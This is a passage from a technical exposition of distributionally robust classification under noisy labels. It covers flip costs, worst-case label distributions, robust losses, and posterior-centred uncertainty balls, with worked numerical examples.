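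Finite flip costs did somewhat better in both papers' experiments. With $\kappa=1$, the 2015 method beat the infinite-cost version by 0.3 to 1 percentage points on six two-class tasks. The 2019 experiments trained a support vector machine, which replaces the logistic loss with the hinge loss $\max(0,1-m)$, on 500 images to separate pairs of similar handwritten digits. Of five flip costs from 0.1 to infinity, 0.25 gave the best accuracy at every radius. At this value, flipping a label costs as much as changing every pixel by a quarter of its range. Neither paper added label errors to its data, so these gains show that a finite $\kappa$ is a useful regulariser, but not whether it helps with noisy labels.

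The papers' formulas for a safe radius do not answer that question either, because they assume that the training labels come from the distribution on which the classifier will be evaluated.

### Which labels the worst case flips

Flipping a label raises the loss by $m$ and costs $\gamma\kappa$, so it pays exactly when

$$m > \gamma\kappa.$$

The labels that flip are the ones with which the classifier agrees most confidently. Here are four invented photographs, with their losses before and after a flip:

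| Photograph | Margin | Loss now | Loss if flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear car, recorded "car" | 4 | 0.02 | 4.02 |
| Fairly clear van, recorded "van" | 2 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| Blurred car, recorded "car" | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Clear van, recorded "car" | −3 | 3.05 | 0.05 |

Let $\kappa=1$, $\|w\|_*=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$, which is enough to flip one label in four. The worst case flips the label of the clear car and raises the average loss by 1. Moving inputs within the same radius would raise it by only 0.25. The last photograph is the one whose label is almost certainly wrong, but the worst case keeps that label because correcting it would lower the loss.

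With a larger budget, the adversary flips labels in order of decreasing margin until the budget runs out or the remaining margins are no larger than $\kappa\|w\|_*$. It uses any budget left over to move inputs. It can never flip more than a share $\varrho=\varepsilon/\kappa$ of the labels. A correctly classified input lies at distance $m/\|w\|_*$ from the decision boundary, and $\gamma$ is at least $\|w\|_*$, so the adversary never flips the label of an example within distance $\kappa$ of the boundary.

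Ambiguous examples tend to lie close to that boundary, and people often mislabel them. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, for example, annotators took a low-resolution truck for an automobile. Random slips fit the worst case no better, since they occur at the same rate on clear and blurred photographs. Consistent errors fit it best. If annotators label nearly every van at dusk as a car, a classifier trained on their labels will be confident that those vans are cars, and the worst case may flip those labels back. But it will flip the labels of clear daylight cars just as readily, because it depends only on the margin.

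In their 2019 paper, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues pictured worst-case data sets for a linear classifier of the digits 3 and 8, fitted by minimising the average hinge loss. They computed the worst case over ten training images at six radii from 0 to 1. With an infinite flip cost, all labels stayed the same and the images became more distorted as the radius grew. With a flip cost of zero, the worst case flips the label of every image that the classifier gets right, even at radius zero, because the hinge loss is higher on the opposite label whenever the margin is positive. The pictures include no flip cost between these extremes, so they cannot show the order in which labels flip.

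### Restraining confidence instead of imitating annotators

The flipped labels can be defended as a way to penalise overconfidence, rather than as a model of an annotator. *Worst-Case Sensitivity* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2020) gives this reading general support, although it does not discuss noisy labels. It shows that, for a small radius, robust optimisation adds a penalty to the expected cost that measures how sensitive the cost is to small changes in the distribution. For a Wasserstein ball, the sensitivity is the largest increase in loss per unit of distance. In robust logistic regression, this is the larger of $\|w\|_*$ and $\max_i m_i/\kappa$, so a small radius penalises either the size of the weights or the single most confident correct prediction.

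A larger radius restrains the margins of more examples. Once a margin passes $\gamma\kappa$, increasing it further raises the flip term by more than it lowers the ordinary loss. Li and colleagues prove that the best $\gamma$ is at most $0.2785/\varepsilon$, so the threshold $\gamma\kappa$ is at most $0.2785/\varrho$. At most a fraction $\varrho$ of the training examples can have margins above $\gamma\kappa$. With $\varrho=0.1$, the fitted classifier can therefore give a probability above 0.94 to at most 10% of the recorded labels, and with $\varrho=0.3$, it can give a probability above 0.72 to at most 30%.

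This does help against wrong labels, though indirectly. The slope of the logistic loss determines how strongly an example affects the weights during training, and a wrong label at margin $-m$ has $e^m$ times the effect of a correct label at margin $m$. Balancing one error takes about 55 correct examples at $m=4$, but fewer than three at $m=1$. A few errors therefore change a classifier less when its margins are modest. This defence justifies limiting the classifier's confidence, but it gives no reason to think that the flipped labels were wrong. The mislabelled van in the table still contributes its full logistic loss at any radius.

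### Narrowing the ball with unlabelled data

Too large a radius can make the classifier too cautious. In one simulation with 100 training examples, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues found that the weights were close to zero once the radius reached 0.1, so the classifier gave every label a probability of about one half. Frogner, Claici and colleagues (2019), in *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally-Robust Learning*, found the same effect with 20 labelled examples from a breast cancer data set. Confidence fell to 0.5 at a radius much smaller than the distance from the training examples to the test data. The radius that maximised the likelihood of the test labels was about 1% of that distance, far too small for the worst-case guarantee to apply.

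Their explanation is that a large ball contains too many unrealistic distributions. Unlabelled inputs are usually cheap, and a large collection of them shows what real inputs look like. Frogner and colleagues therefore keep only those distributions in the ball that meet two further conditions. The inputs must follow the distribution of the unlabelled data, and the share of each class must lie within a given interval:

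$$\bigl\{Q:\; W_1(Q,\hat P)\le\varepsilon,\quad Q_X = P_X,\quad \underline p_k \le Q(Y=k)\le \overline p_k \text{ for every } k\bigr\}.$$

Here $Q_X$ is the distribution of inputs under $Q$, and $P_X$ is the one learned from the unlabelled data. The adversary can no longer create strange photographs and must instead spread the labelled examples over real unlabelled ones. It is penalised for the distance between them and for any change of label.

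Duality again makes the problem manageable. The dual problem has one multiplier for distance, one for each labelled example and one for the share of each class. For every unlabelled photograph, the worst case is the label and the labelled example of origin that give the highest loss once the multiplier terms are included. Training then averages this value over the unlabelled photographs, which ordinary stochastic gradient methods can do in small batches. On 14 real data sets, the smaller set of distributions often gave useful classifiers with meaningful guarantees where the full ball gave neither.

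That is good evidence for cases where labels are scarce, the problem they set out to solve. Wrong labels are harder to rule out this way, because fixing the distribution of inputs doesn't determine which photographs show vans. The class intervals limit only the net effect of the flips, so the adversary can still relabel equal numbers of cars as vans and vans as cars.

The intervals can also be wrong. Frogner and colleagues suggest taking them from prior knowledge, another data set or the training labels. In the earlier car-and-van example, annotators mislabel vans more often than cars. If half of all vehicles are cars, the recorded share of cars is 60%, and a narrow interval taken from the training labels would exclude the true share of 50%.

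### A worst case over class weights

Robust logistic regression has one budget for the whole data set. Zhu, Ying and Yang, in *Label Distributionally Robust Losses for Multi-class Classification*, give each example its own worst case and fix the multiplier $\gamma$ instead of the radius. Let $s_k$ be the classifier's score for class $k$ before it turns scores into probabilities. Their loss for an input with the recorded label $\tilde y$ is

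$$\max_{p}\;\sum_{k=1}^K p_k\,(s_k - s_{\tilde y} + c_k) \;-\; \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u),$$

where $p$ is a set of non-negative class weights that sum to one and $u$ gives every class the weight $1/K$. The constant $c_k$ is an optional safety margin, which is zero for the recorded class. Each term compares the score of one class with that of the recorded class, and the adversary puts more weight on the classes that come out ahead. The Kullback-Leibler term charges it for moving away from equal weights. The recorded label thus sets the baseline for every comparison, but the centre of the neighbourhood is the uniform distribution.

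The maximum has a closed form:

$$\gamma\,\ln\Bigl[\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K \exp\Bigl(\frac{s_k-s_{\tilde y}+c_k}{\gamma}\Bigr)\Bigr].$$

Several familiar losses are special cases. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the strongest rival, which gives the Crammer-Singer loss of multi-class support vector machines. At $\gamma=1$, the loss is cross-entropy, apart from a constant and the safety margins. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, the weights become equal and the loss becomes the average score gap.

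A large $\gamma$ tolerates label noise better, although a small $\gamma$ looks more robust because it gives the adversary more freedom. The reason lies in the upward pull that a recorded label exerts on its own score, which has strength $1-p_{\tilde y}$. For example, suppose two photographs are recorded as "car", with no safety margins. The classifier gives the first a score of 3 for "van" and 0 for the other two classes, so its label is probably wrong. It gives the second a score of 3 for "car" and 0 for the others, so its label is probably right.

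| Penalty $\gamma$ | Loss | Pull of the wrong label | Pull of the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Crammer-Singer | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | Cross-entropy | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 10 | In between | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Infinite | Average score gap | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With cross-entropy, a wrong label influences the model about ten times as much as a correct one. An infinite penalty makes their influence equal, so the correct labels have more influence overall because there are more of them.

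The loss at the infinite end has an exact guarantee because it is symmetric, meaning that its values on all $K$ possible labels add up to a constant, whatever the classifier predicts. Under symmetric noise with rate $\tau$, the expected loss against the recorded label is the clean loss times $1-K\tau/(K-1)$, the same multiplier as for class probabilities, plus a constant. When that multiplier is positive, both losses have the same minimiser, even if the available classifiers are too simple to match the true probabilities. Cross-entropy's tolerance of symmetric noise, by contrast, depends on a classifier flexible enough to fit the noisy probabilities.

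But an infinite penalty gives a poorer fit. A well-classified photograph then influences training as much as a badly classified one, so difficult cases get little emphasis. The loss also falls without limit as the scores grow, so the theory has to bound the scores. Zhu, Ying and Yang warn that training at this extreme may converge slowly. For any finite positive $\gamma$ and equal safety margins, they prove that minimising the loss with unlimited data and a flexible classifier ranks all the classes in the correct order of probability. Under label noise, that is the order of the noisy probabilities.

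They also let $\gamma$ vary between examples. Starting from a high value $\gamma_0$, the adaptive version updates it as

$$\gamma = \max\Bigl(0,\;\gamma_0 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u)\Bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ controls how far it can fall. The idea is that the classifier will be less certain about mislabelled examples, so their weights stay nearly equal and $\gamma$ stays high. On a small vowel-recognition data set, wrongly labelled examples did receive higher values on average. But without safety margins the recorded label cancels out of the weights, which become $p_k\propto e^{s_k/\gamma}$. The rule therefore responds to how confident the prediction is, and ignores whether it agrees with the label. The two photographs in the table would get the same $\gamma$.

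In tests on seven data sets, each with clean labels and with six kinds of added noise, the adaptive loss had the best average rank for accuracy among 15 losses, at 2.2. The fixed version came second at 2.4, cross-entropy third at 4.7 and the Crammer-Singer loss ninth at 8.7. Mean absolute error, another symmetric loss, came last at 14.7, which suggests that complete noise tolerance reduces accuracy too much in practice. Average ranks do not show how large the differences in accuracy were.

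The test on real noise is more informative. On 50 classes of WebVision, a collection of images gathered by web search, the adaptive loss reached 69.9% accuracy, the fixed version 69.0% and cross-entropy 66.4%. The adaptive loss's lead over the best competing methods depended on the training set-up. A loss based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence scored 65.0% in that comparison. With the settings from the paper that proposed it, it scored 70.4% and the adaptive loss 70.8%.

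## Minimising the worst case around an estimated true-label distribution

If a clear photograph of a van is recorded as "car", robust logistic regression treats it as a car at full weight, whatever the radius. A noise model can lower that weight. Suppose the probabilities before labelling are 0.04 for a car, 0.95 for a van and 0.01 for a truck. Given the recorded label "car" and the three-vehicle transition matrix, Bayes's rule gives posterior probabilities of about 0.13 for a car and 0.87 for a van, so the wrong label keeps about an eighth of its weight.

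That posterior may be wrong, so Guo and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) use it as the reference distribution and minimise the worst-case loss over a ball of distributions around it.

### Letting only the true label vary

Each training example has an input $X$, one or more recorded labels $\tilde Y$, and a true label $Y$ that nobody observed. The joint distribution of the three splits into the distribution of $(X,\tilde Y)$ and the true-label posterior. The training data are a direct sample of the inputs and recorded labels, so more data is enough to learn that part. The posterior is the part that depends on assumptions about the noise, and it is the only part that Guo and colleagues let the adversary change. Write $\hat P(\cdot\mid X,\tilde Y)$ for the estimated posterior. Their objective is

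$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}_{X,\tilde Y}\Bigl[\;\sup_{Q:\;W_p(Q,\,\hat P(\cdot\mid X,\tilde Y))\,\le\,\varepsilon}\;\sum_{j} Q_j\,\ell(f(X),j)\Bigr].$$

The inner sum is the posterior-weighted loss, with a distribution $Q$ in place of the estimated posterior. The supremum is the largest value of this loss over all $Q$ within $\varepsilon$ of the estimate, for one photograph and its recorded labels. The expectation then averages these worst cases over the actual distribution of photographs and recorded labels. At radius zero, this is ordinary posterior-weighted training. If the true posterior is within $\varepsilon$ of the estimate for every photograph, the objective is an upper bound on the true risk.

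Parts of this formulation are older. For supervised learning in general, Farnia and Tse (2016), in *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*, also fixed the input distribution to that of the training data and minimised the worst case over the distribution of labels given inputs. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) put a total variation ball around each given label and rewrote the resulting problem as cross-entropy plus a penalty on the gaps between the classifier's scores for different classes. The new element is the centre of the ball, which is now an estimate of the true-label distribution instead of the annotator's label.

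A noise model can also shape the whole ambiguity set. *Is Noisy Data a Blessing in Disguise?* (2025) starts with a Wasserstein ball around the observed, noisy distribution, and counts a true distribution as plausible if adding the noise would give a distribution inside that ball. In the earlier car-and-van example, a true share $s$ of cars produces a recorded share of $0.3+0.6s$. If the ball allows recorded shares from 54% to 66%, the plausible true shares run from 40% to 60%. An error in the matrix would misplace this whole range. Guo and colleagues instead use the noise model only to find the centre, and rely on the radius to cover the model's errors.

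### The dual for one photograph

The supremum looks difficult because it ranges over infinitely many distributions, but with $K$ labels it is a small linear programme. Fix a photograph and write $\ell_k$ for the loss on label $k$. The adversary chooses a transport plan $\pi$, where $\pi_{jk}$ is the probability moved from label $j$ to label $k$, to solve

$$\max_{\pi\ge 0}\;\sum_{j,k}\pi_{jk}\,\ell_k\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_k \pi_{jk}=\hat P_j\;\text{ for each } j,\qquad \sum_{j,k}c(j,k)^p\,\pi_{jk}\le\varepsilon^p.$$

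Every linear programme has a dual with one variable for each constraint. The budget gets the multiplier $\gamma$, and the supply of each label $j$ gets a variable $v_j$. The dual minimises $\gamma\varepsilon^p+\sum_j\hat P_j v_j$, with the requirement that $v_j\ge\ell_k-\gamma\,c(j,k)^p$ for every $k$. The smallest $v_j$ that meets the requirement is the largest of those right-hand sides, so the worst-case risk for the photograph equals

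$$\min_{\gamma\ge 0}\;\Bigl\{\gamma\varepsilon^p+\sum_j \hat P_j\,\max_k\bigl[\ell_k-\gamma\,c(j,k)^p\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

For continuous outcomes, duality needs further conditions on when an expectation and an optimisation can be swapped. *A Short and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) works out these conditions. The difficulty doesn't arise when the set of labels is finite.

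With the flat flip cost, each label has only two options. It can stay where it is, or switch to the label with the highest loss and pay $\gamma\kappa^p$. Take the poor photograph from the first section, with reference (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for car, van and truck and prediction (0.8, 0.15, 0.05). "Truck" has the highest loss. Let $p=1$, $\kappa=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and try several values of the multiplier:

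| Multiplier $\gamma$ | Labels that switch to "truck" | Value of the expression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Car and van | 3.00 |
| 1 | Car and van | 2.20 |
| 2 | Car | 1.58 |
| 2.77 | Car breaks even | 1.11 |
| 4 | None | 1.24 |

Every row gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk, and the lowest bound, 1.11, equals the worst case found earlier by moving probability directly. The best multiplier is the loss gap between "truck" and "car". It is also the rate at which the worst-case risk grows with the budget, so raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.10 to 0.11 would add about 0.028.

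### One multiplier for the whole data set

The exact objective has a separate multiplier for every photograph, because the minimum over $\gamma$ sits inside the expectation. Guo and colleagues move it outside:

$$\min_{\gamma\ge0}\;\Bigl\{\gamma\varepsilon^p+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j}\hat P_{ij}\,\max_k\bigl[\ell_{ik}-\gamma\,c(j,k)^p\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

Here $\hat P_{ij}$ is the estimated posterior of class $j$ for example $i$, and $\ell_{ik}$ is the loss on label $k$ for that example. The new value can't be lower than the old one, since a shared $\gamma$ can't do better on any example than that example's own best $\gamma$. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (2021) includes a general lemma that a minimum and an expectation can be swapped exactly if the minimiser can differ at each data point. With a single $\gamma$, the swap gives only an upper bound.

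Guo and colleagues make the exchange to avoid solving one optimisation problem inside another. With a flat flip cost, however, the inner problem is easy, because the rule for total variation balls solves it directly. The exchange matters because it changes the ambiguity set. For $p=1$, they prove that the new expression is the worst-case risk when the average distance from the reference is at most $\varepsilon$, with no limit on the distance at any one photograph. With a flat cost, the same holds for every order $p$, and the average share of label probability moved is at most $\varrho$.

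The difference appears when we add a second photograph on which the classifier is undecided, with prediction (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) and reference (0.4, 0.38, 0.22). If each photograph has its own radius $\varrho=0.1$, the worst case adds 0.277 to the loss on the first and 0.047 to the loss on the second, for an average of 0.162. If the two share a budget, the adversary leaves the second unchanged and moves 0.2 of the probability on the first. The first photograph's label distribution becomes (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), twice the nominal radius from its reference, and the average increase rises to 0.277.

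This larger set can contain the true posterior at a much smaller radius. Suppose the estimated posterior is off by 0.6 on the 5% of photographs taken at dusk and exact on all the others. Separate balls would need $\varrho\ge0.6$ everywhere to contain the truth, which is useless for training, because with two classes a ball that large contains an even split for every photograph. An average budget needs only $\varrho=0.03$. Mistakes in a noise model may well be uneven in this way, so the bound on the true risk is easier to obtain from the relaxed problem than from the original. The disadvantage is that the adversary uses the budget wherever the loss rises most, which need not be on the dusk photographs.

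The relaxed problem is also close to robust logistic regression. With two classes and the recorded label as the reference, it becomes the previous section's formula with fixed inputs. The posterior changes each label's weight but not how the adversary uses its budget.

### The worst case as a sorted list

With the flat flip cost, the shared worst case has a closed form. For photograph $i$ and label $j$, let

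$$\alpha_{ij}=\max_k \ell_{ik}-\ell_{ij}$$

be the extra loss from switching the label to the class that the classifier considers least likely. For cross-entropy, this is the logarithm of the ratio between the predicted probabilities of $j$ and of the least likely class. Each label term also has a weight of $\hat P_{ij}/n$, which is the most probability that the adversary can take from it. The adversary sorts all $nK$ terms by $\alpha$ and takes probability from the top of the list until it has moved a share $\varrho$.

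Suppose a data set has ten photographs. One shows a clear van, with prediction (0.04, 0.95, 0.01) and reference (0.05, 0.9, 0.05). One is the poor photograph recorded as "car". The other eight are undecided, with the same prediction and reference as the second photograph above. At $\varrho=0.1$, the list is

| Label term | Extra loss $\alpha$ | Weight | Amount moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear van, "van" | 4.55 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
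| Poor photograph, "car" | 2.77 | 0.070 | 0.010 |
| Clear van, "car" | 1.39 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Poor photograph, "van" | 1.10 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Eight undecided, "car" | 0.47 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Eight undecided, "van" | 0.34 | 0.304 | 0 |

The "truck" terms come last and have $\alpha=0$. The worst-case risk exceeds the nominal risk by $0.090\times4.55+0.010\times2.77\approx0.44$. The budget runs out in the second row, which gives the multiplier $\gamma=2.77/\kappa^p$.

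In general, let $s$ be the position at which the budget runs out, and let $\hat P_{(t)}$ and $\alpha_{(t)}$ be the posterior and extra loss of the term at position $t$. Then

$$\text{worst-case risk}=\text{nominal risk}+\frac1n\sum_{t<s}\hat P_{(t)}\,\alpha_{(t)}+\Bigl(\varrho-\frac1n\sum_{t<s}\hat P_{(t)}\Bigr)\alpha_{(s)},\qquad \gamma=\frac{\alpha_{(s)}}{\kappa^p}.$$

The bracket is the part of the last term that still fits within the adversary's limit. It is at most $1/n$, so Guo and colleagues treat it as a small remainder. It is noticeable in a data set of ten, where it accounts for 0.028 of the 0.44, but would be negligible in one of 50,000 photographs.

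A larger budget reaches further down the list and lowers the multiplier. In the example, $\gamma\kappa^p$ is 4.55 at $\varrho=0.05$, 2.77 at $\varrho=0.1$ and 0.47 at $\varrho=0.2$. A high multiplier penalises switching heavily, which keeps training close to the nominal risk, and lowering it exposes more of the data to the adversary. The list also changes as the classifier learns, so their training algorithm keeps updating $\gamma$.

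As in robust logistic regression, the adversary starts with the most confident predictions, and Guo and colleagues likewise describe the extra term as a way to stop the classifier from becoming too confident. With three classes, the adversary's changes look even less like annotators' mistakes. It relabels the clear van as a truck, the class to which the classifier gives the lowest probability, whereas an annotator would be more likely to call it a car.

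### The best prediction for a single photograph

Guo and colleagues also work out which prediction would minimise the worst-case loss if the training set contained just one photograph and the classifier could predict anything for it. Start with two classes. Let $h(t)$ be the loss when the classifier gives the correct label a probability of $t$, let $q$ be the posterior probability of "car", and let $t$ now be the classifier's probability for "car". If $t$ is above one half and $q$ is at least $\varrho$, the adversary moves $\varrho$ from "car" to "van", and the worst-case loss is

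$$(q-\varrho)\,h(t)+(1-q+\varrho)\,h(1-t).$$

If $t$ is below one half, the adversary moves probability in the other direction. At one half, both labels have the same loss, so the adversary cannot increase the expected loss.

The linear loss $h(t)=1-t$ is the simplest case. It equals the chance of an error when the classifier draws its answer at random from its own predicted probabilities. Because the worst-case loss is then a straight line in $t$, the best answer lies at an end of the range. Predicting "car" with certainty has a worst-case loss of $1-q+\varrho$, and answering one half has a loss of 0.5. The first is no larger when

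$$q\ge\tfrac12+\varrho.$$

With $\varrho=0.1$, the classifier should commit to "car" when the posterior is 0.8, where the worst-case loss is 0.3. When the posterior is 0.58, it should answer one half, because committing could lead to a loss of 0.52. In the earlier example, the three annotators' conflicting labels gave a posterior of 0.78 for "van", which would justify committing for $\varrho$ up to 0.28.

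Guo and colleagues restate the rule as a likelihood ratio test. The classifier commits when the posterior of one class is at least

$$\frac{1/2+\varrho}{1/2-\varrho}$$

times that of the other. This threshold is 1.5 at $\varrho=0.1$, 2.33 at $\varrho=0.2$ and 4 at $\varrho=0.3$. Strictly, the ratio of posteriors is a likelihood ratio only if the two classes were equally probable before anyone labelled the photograph. If cars were twice as probable as vans to begin with, a ratio of 1.5 in favour of "car" would mean that the recorded labels pointed slightly towards "van".

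For other concave losses, the commitment threshold is $\varrho$ plus the fraction

$$\frac{h(0)-h(1/2)}{h(0)-h(1)},$$

which is one half for a linear loss and smaller for a strictly concave one. The theorem needs a correction there. With $h(t)=1-t^2$ and $\varrho=0.1$, the threshold is 0.35, and both classes meet it when the posterior is 0.55 for "car" and 0.45 for "van". The formula then recommends two opposite answers. Comparing their worst-case losses shows that the right one is the class with the higher posterior. The corresponding ratio threshold is 0.54, although Guo and colleagues state that it always exceeds one. None of this affects the linear loss.

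### What changes with cross-entropy

Cross-entropy is convex, and its best answer is usually between one half and certainty. Guo and colleagues give the condition for the best $t$ in terms of the slope of the loss:

$$(1-q+\varrho)\,h'(1-t)=(q-\varrho)\,h'(t).$$

For $h(t)=-\ln t$, the slope is $h'(t)=-1/t$. Substituting it gives

$$\frac{1-q+\varrho}{1-t}=\frac{q-\varrho}{t},\qquad\text{so}\qquad t=q-\varrho,$$

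as long as that is above one half. The best prediction is therefore the posterior shrunk by $\varrho$ towards one half. With $\varrho=0.1$, a posterior of 0.8 becomes 0.7. A posterior of 0.58 would shrink past the middle, so it stops at 0.5. A linear loss gives the classifier a decision to make at each photograph, whereas cross-entropy gives it a slightly less confident target.

There is a general reason for this answer. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, study a game in which one player states a probability for each outcome and nature chooses the true distribution from a known set. The player's loss is cross-entropy. They show that when the set is closed and convex, the best prediction against the worst case is, under very general conditions, the distribution in the set with the highest entropy,

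$$H(Q)=-\sum_k Q_k\ln Q_k.$$

Entropy is highest when all outcomes are equally likely, so the best prediction is the most even one within the radius. For two classes, this means moving the posterior by $\varrho$ towards one half. For the poor photograph in the first section, it means moving from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2).

Grünwald and Dawid extend the result to other losses by defining an entropy for each one, which is the lowest expected loss possible under a given distribution. For the linear loss, this is one minus the largest class probability. The theorem gives the best response to the worst distribution in a set, but they do not present it as a reason to adopt worst-case reasoning, and they warn that minimax methods have problems of their own.

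### Three or more classes

With more than two classes and a linear loss, the best prediction spreads its probability evenly over a few of the most probable classes. Sort the posterior probabilities as $\hat P_{(1)}\ge\hat P_{(2)}\ge\dots$, and for each number of classes $k$ below $K$ compute

$$\frac{1}{k}\Bigl(\sum_{j=1}^{k}\hat P_{(j)}-\varrho\Bigr).$$

This is the lowest probability of a correct answer that the adversary can force if the classifier chooses at random among the top $k$ classes. When $k = K$, the value is $1/K$, since the adversary can't change the accuracy of a uniform guess over all the classes. The classifier should use the $k$ with the highest value.

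Take the undecided photograph, with posterior (0.4, 0.38, 0.22) for car, van and truck, and let $\varrho=0.1$:

| Prediction | Worst-case probability of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Car only | $0.4-0.1=0.30$ |
| Car or van, 1/2 each | $(0.78-0.1)/2=0.34$ |
| All three, 1/3 each | 0.333 |

The answer is (1/2, 1/2, 0) because "car" leads "van" by only 0.02, well within the radius, while "truck" is far enough behind to exclude. *Consistent Robust Adversarial Prediction for General Multiclass Classification* (2018) found a related structure for the ordinary error rate, with a training loss that compares non-empty subsets of the classes.

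That answer cannot be optimal for cross-entropy, because giving "truck" a probability of zero makes the loss infinite if the photograph does show a truck. The best prediction for cross-entropy is the most even distribution within the radius, (0.34, 0.34, 0.32). The same distribution is the worst case for both losses, even though their best predictions are very different. It is the worst case for the linear loss because it makes the largest class probability as small as the radius allows.

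For a full commitment to one class, the linear-loss theorem requires the top posterior to exceed both $1/K$ and the second-highest posterior by at least $\varrho$. Guo and colleagues also extend the two-class ratio test to many classes by comparing the top two posteriors. They present both as versions of the same rule, but the rules can disagree. Suppose there are ten classes and $\varrho=0.1$:

- If the top two posteriors are 0.45 and 0.34, the lead is 0.11 and the theorem recommends committing. The ratio is only 1.32, below the threshold of 1.5.
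- If the top posterior is 0.18 and the other nine are about 0.09 each, the ratio is almost 2, so the ratio test commits. The theorem recommends a uniform guess, because 0.18 is less than 0.2.

Their training algorithm uses the ratio test with a threshold chosen in advance, so the theorem motivates the rule without determining it.

### One photograph or many

The results for a single photograph come from the relaxed objective, but with only one photograph there is nothing to share the budget with. Separate and shared multipliers then give the same answer. In a real data set they don't, and solving the relaxed objective for two photographs shows how much changes. Suppose again that the classifier can make any prediction at each one, that $\varrho=0.1$, and that the posteriors for "car" are 0.95 and 0.58:

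| Loss and budget | Prediction at posterior 0.95 | Prediction at posterior 0.58 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, separate | 1 | 0.5 |
| Linear, shared | 1 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy, separate | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| Cross-entropy, shared | 0.75 | 0.58 |

For cross-entropy, the shared budget caps the confidence of the prediction. For a given multiplier, the best prediction equals the posterior until the log-odds $\ln(t/(1-t))$ reach $\gamma\kappa^p$, and it stays at that level for any higher posterior. The cap is the value at which the average reduction equals $\varrho$. Here a cap of 0.75 lowers the prediction for the first photograph by 0.2 and leaves the second, uncertain one at its posterior, for an average reduction of 0.1. Separate balls would have completely erased the information in the second photograph's posterior.

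The linear loss behaves even more differently. Write $m_i$ for the larger of the two posteriors at photograph $i$, and let $g=\gamma\kappa^p$, between 0 and 1. After choosing the best prediction at every photograph for a given $g$, the worst-case risk is

$$\frac12+g\Bigl(\varrho-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl(m_i-\tfrac12\bigr)\Bigr).$$

This is linear in $g$, so its minimum is at one end. If the posteriors exceed one half by more than $\varrho$ on average, $g=1$ is best and the classifier commits on every photograph, even one with a posterior of 0.51. If the average excess is less than $\varrho$, the classifier predicts one half for every photograph. In the example, the average excess is 0.265, which is more than $\varrho$, so the classifier commits on both photographs.

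This is because answering one half on an uncertain photograph no longer lowers the worst-case loss. The adversary can use the same budget on the confident photograph instead, so answering one half only raises the nominal loss slightly. A test that accepts confident examples and sets aside doubtful ones therefore follows from the objective that Guo and colleagues start with, which puts a separate ball at each photograph, but not from the relaxed objective they use for training, which takes the worst case over the whole data set. Even so, the test may be a sensible way to choose examples.

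### The loss in the theorem and the loss in training

The loss is a second gap between the theory and the experiments. Guo and colleagues use the commitment rule to assign pseudo-labels, which form the reference distribution for robust training. The rule comes from a concave or linear loss, but they train their networks with cross-entropy. Since their theory needs a bounded loss, they clip the predicted probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

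Between those limits, the clipped loss is still convex. The theorem for convex losses recommends full commitment only when the posterior is at least

$$\varrho+\frac{h'(0)}{h'(0)+h'(1)}.$$

Using the slopes at the two clipping points, $-100$ and about $-1.01$, in place of $h'(0)$ and $h'(1)$ gives a fraction of 0.99. Full commitment then needs a posterior of $0.99+\varrho$, which is impossible for any $\varrho$ above 0.01. At $\varrho=0.1$, the required posterior is 1.09, whereas the linear-loss rule would commit at 0.6.

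The linear loss is arguably the right guide for choosing labels, because users usually care about how often a classifier is wrong, and the linear loss is closer to that than cross-entropy is. But a network trained with cross-entropy also learns how confident to be, and choosing its labels with a different loss affects its targets. With two classes and $\varrho=0.1$, posteriors of 0.65 and 0.99 both pass the linear-loss test. Both become hard labels with a reference probability of 1, and the target prediction under robust training with cross-entropy is then 0.9 for each. If the original posteriors had stayed at the centre of separate balls, the targets would have been 0.55 and 0.89. For the posterior of 0.65, converting to a hard label adds 0.35 to the reference probability, more than three times what the radius then takes away.

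## Minimising the best case instead, and the dispute over direction

The methods in the last two sections use the radius to make training harder, but other researchers would use it to make training easier. Once a classifier has roughly learned what vans look like, it gives a clear image of a van a low probability of being a car, so a van labelled "car" has a high loss. If high losses usually mean wrong labels, it makes sense to train on the distribution within the radius that has the lowest loss.

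### The same losses in both directions

Suppose three training photographs have losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0, and the third has the wrong label. The reference distribution $\hat P$ gives each a weight of one third. An adversary may change the weights, but pays $\gamma$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from $\hat P$. The worst case and the best case are

$$\max_Q\Bigl\{\sum_i Q_i\ell_i-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\hat P)\Bigr\}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_Q\Bigl\{\sum_i Q_i\ell_i+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\hat P)\Bigr\}.$$

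Setting the derivatives to zero gives weights proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\gamma}$ in the worst case and $e^{-\ell_i/\gamma}$ in the best. With $\gamma=1$, they are:

| Loss | Reference weight | Worst-case weight | Best-case weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33% | 5% | 51% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 5% | 46% |
| 3.0 (wrong label) | 33% | 90% | 3% |

The effect on training also depends on the size of the loss gradient with respect to each label's own score, which for cross-entropy is one minus the label's predicted probability. In plain training, the wrong label supplies 77% of the total gradient size. Minimising the worst case raises that share to 98%, and minimising the best case lowers it to 17%.

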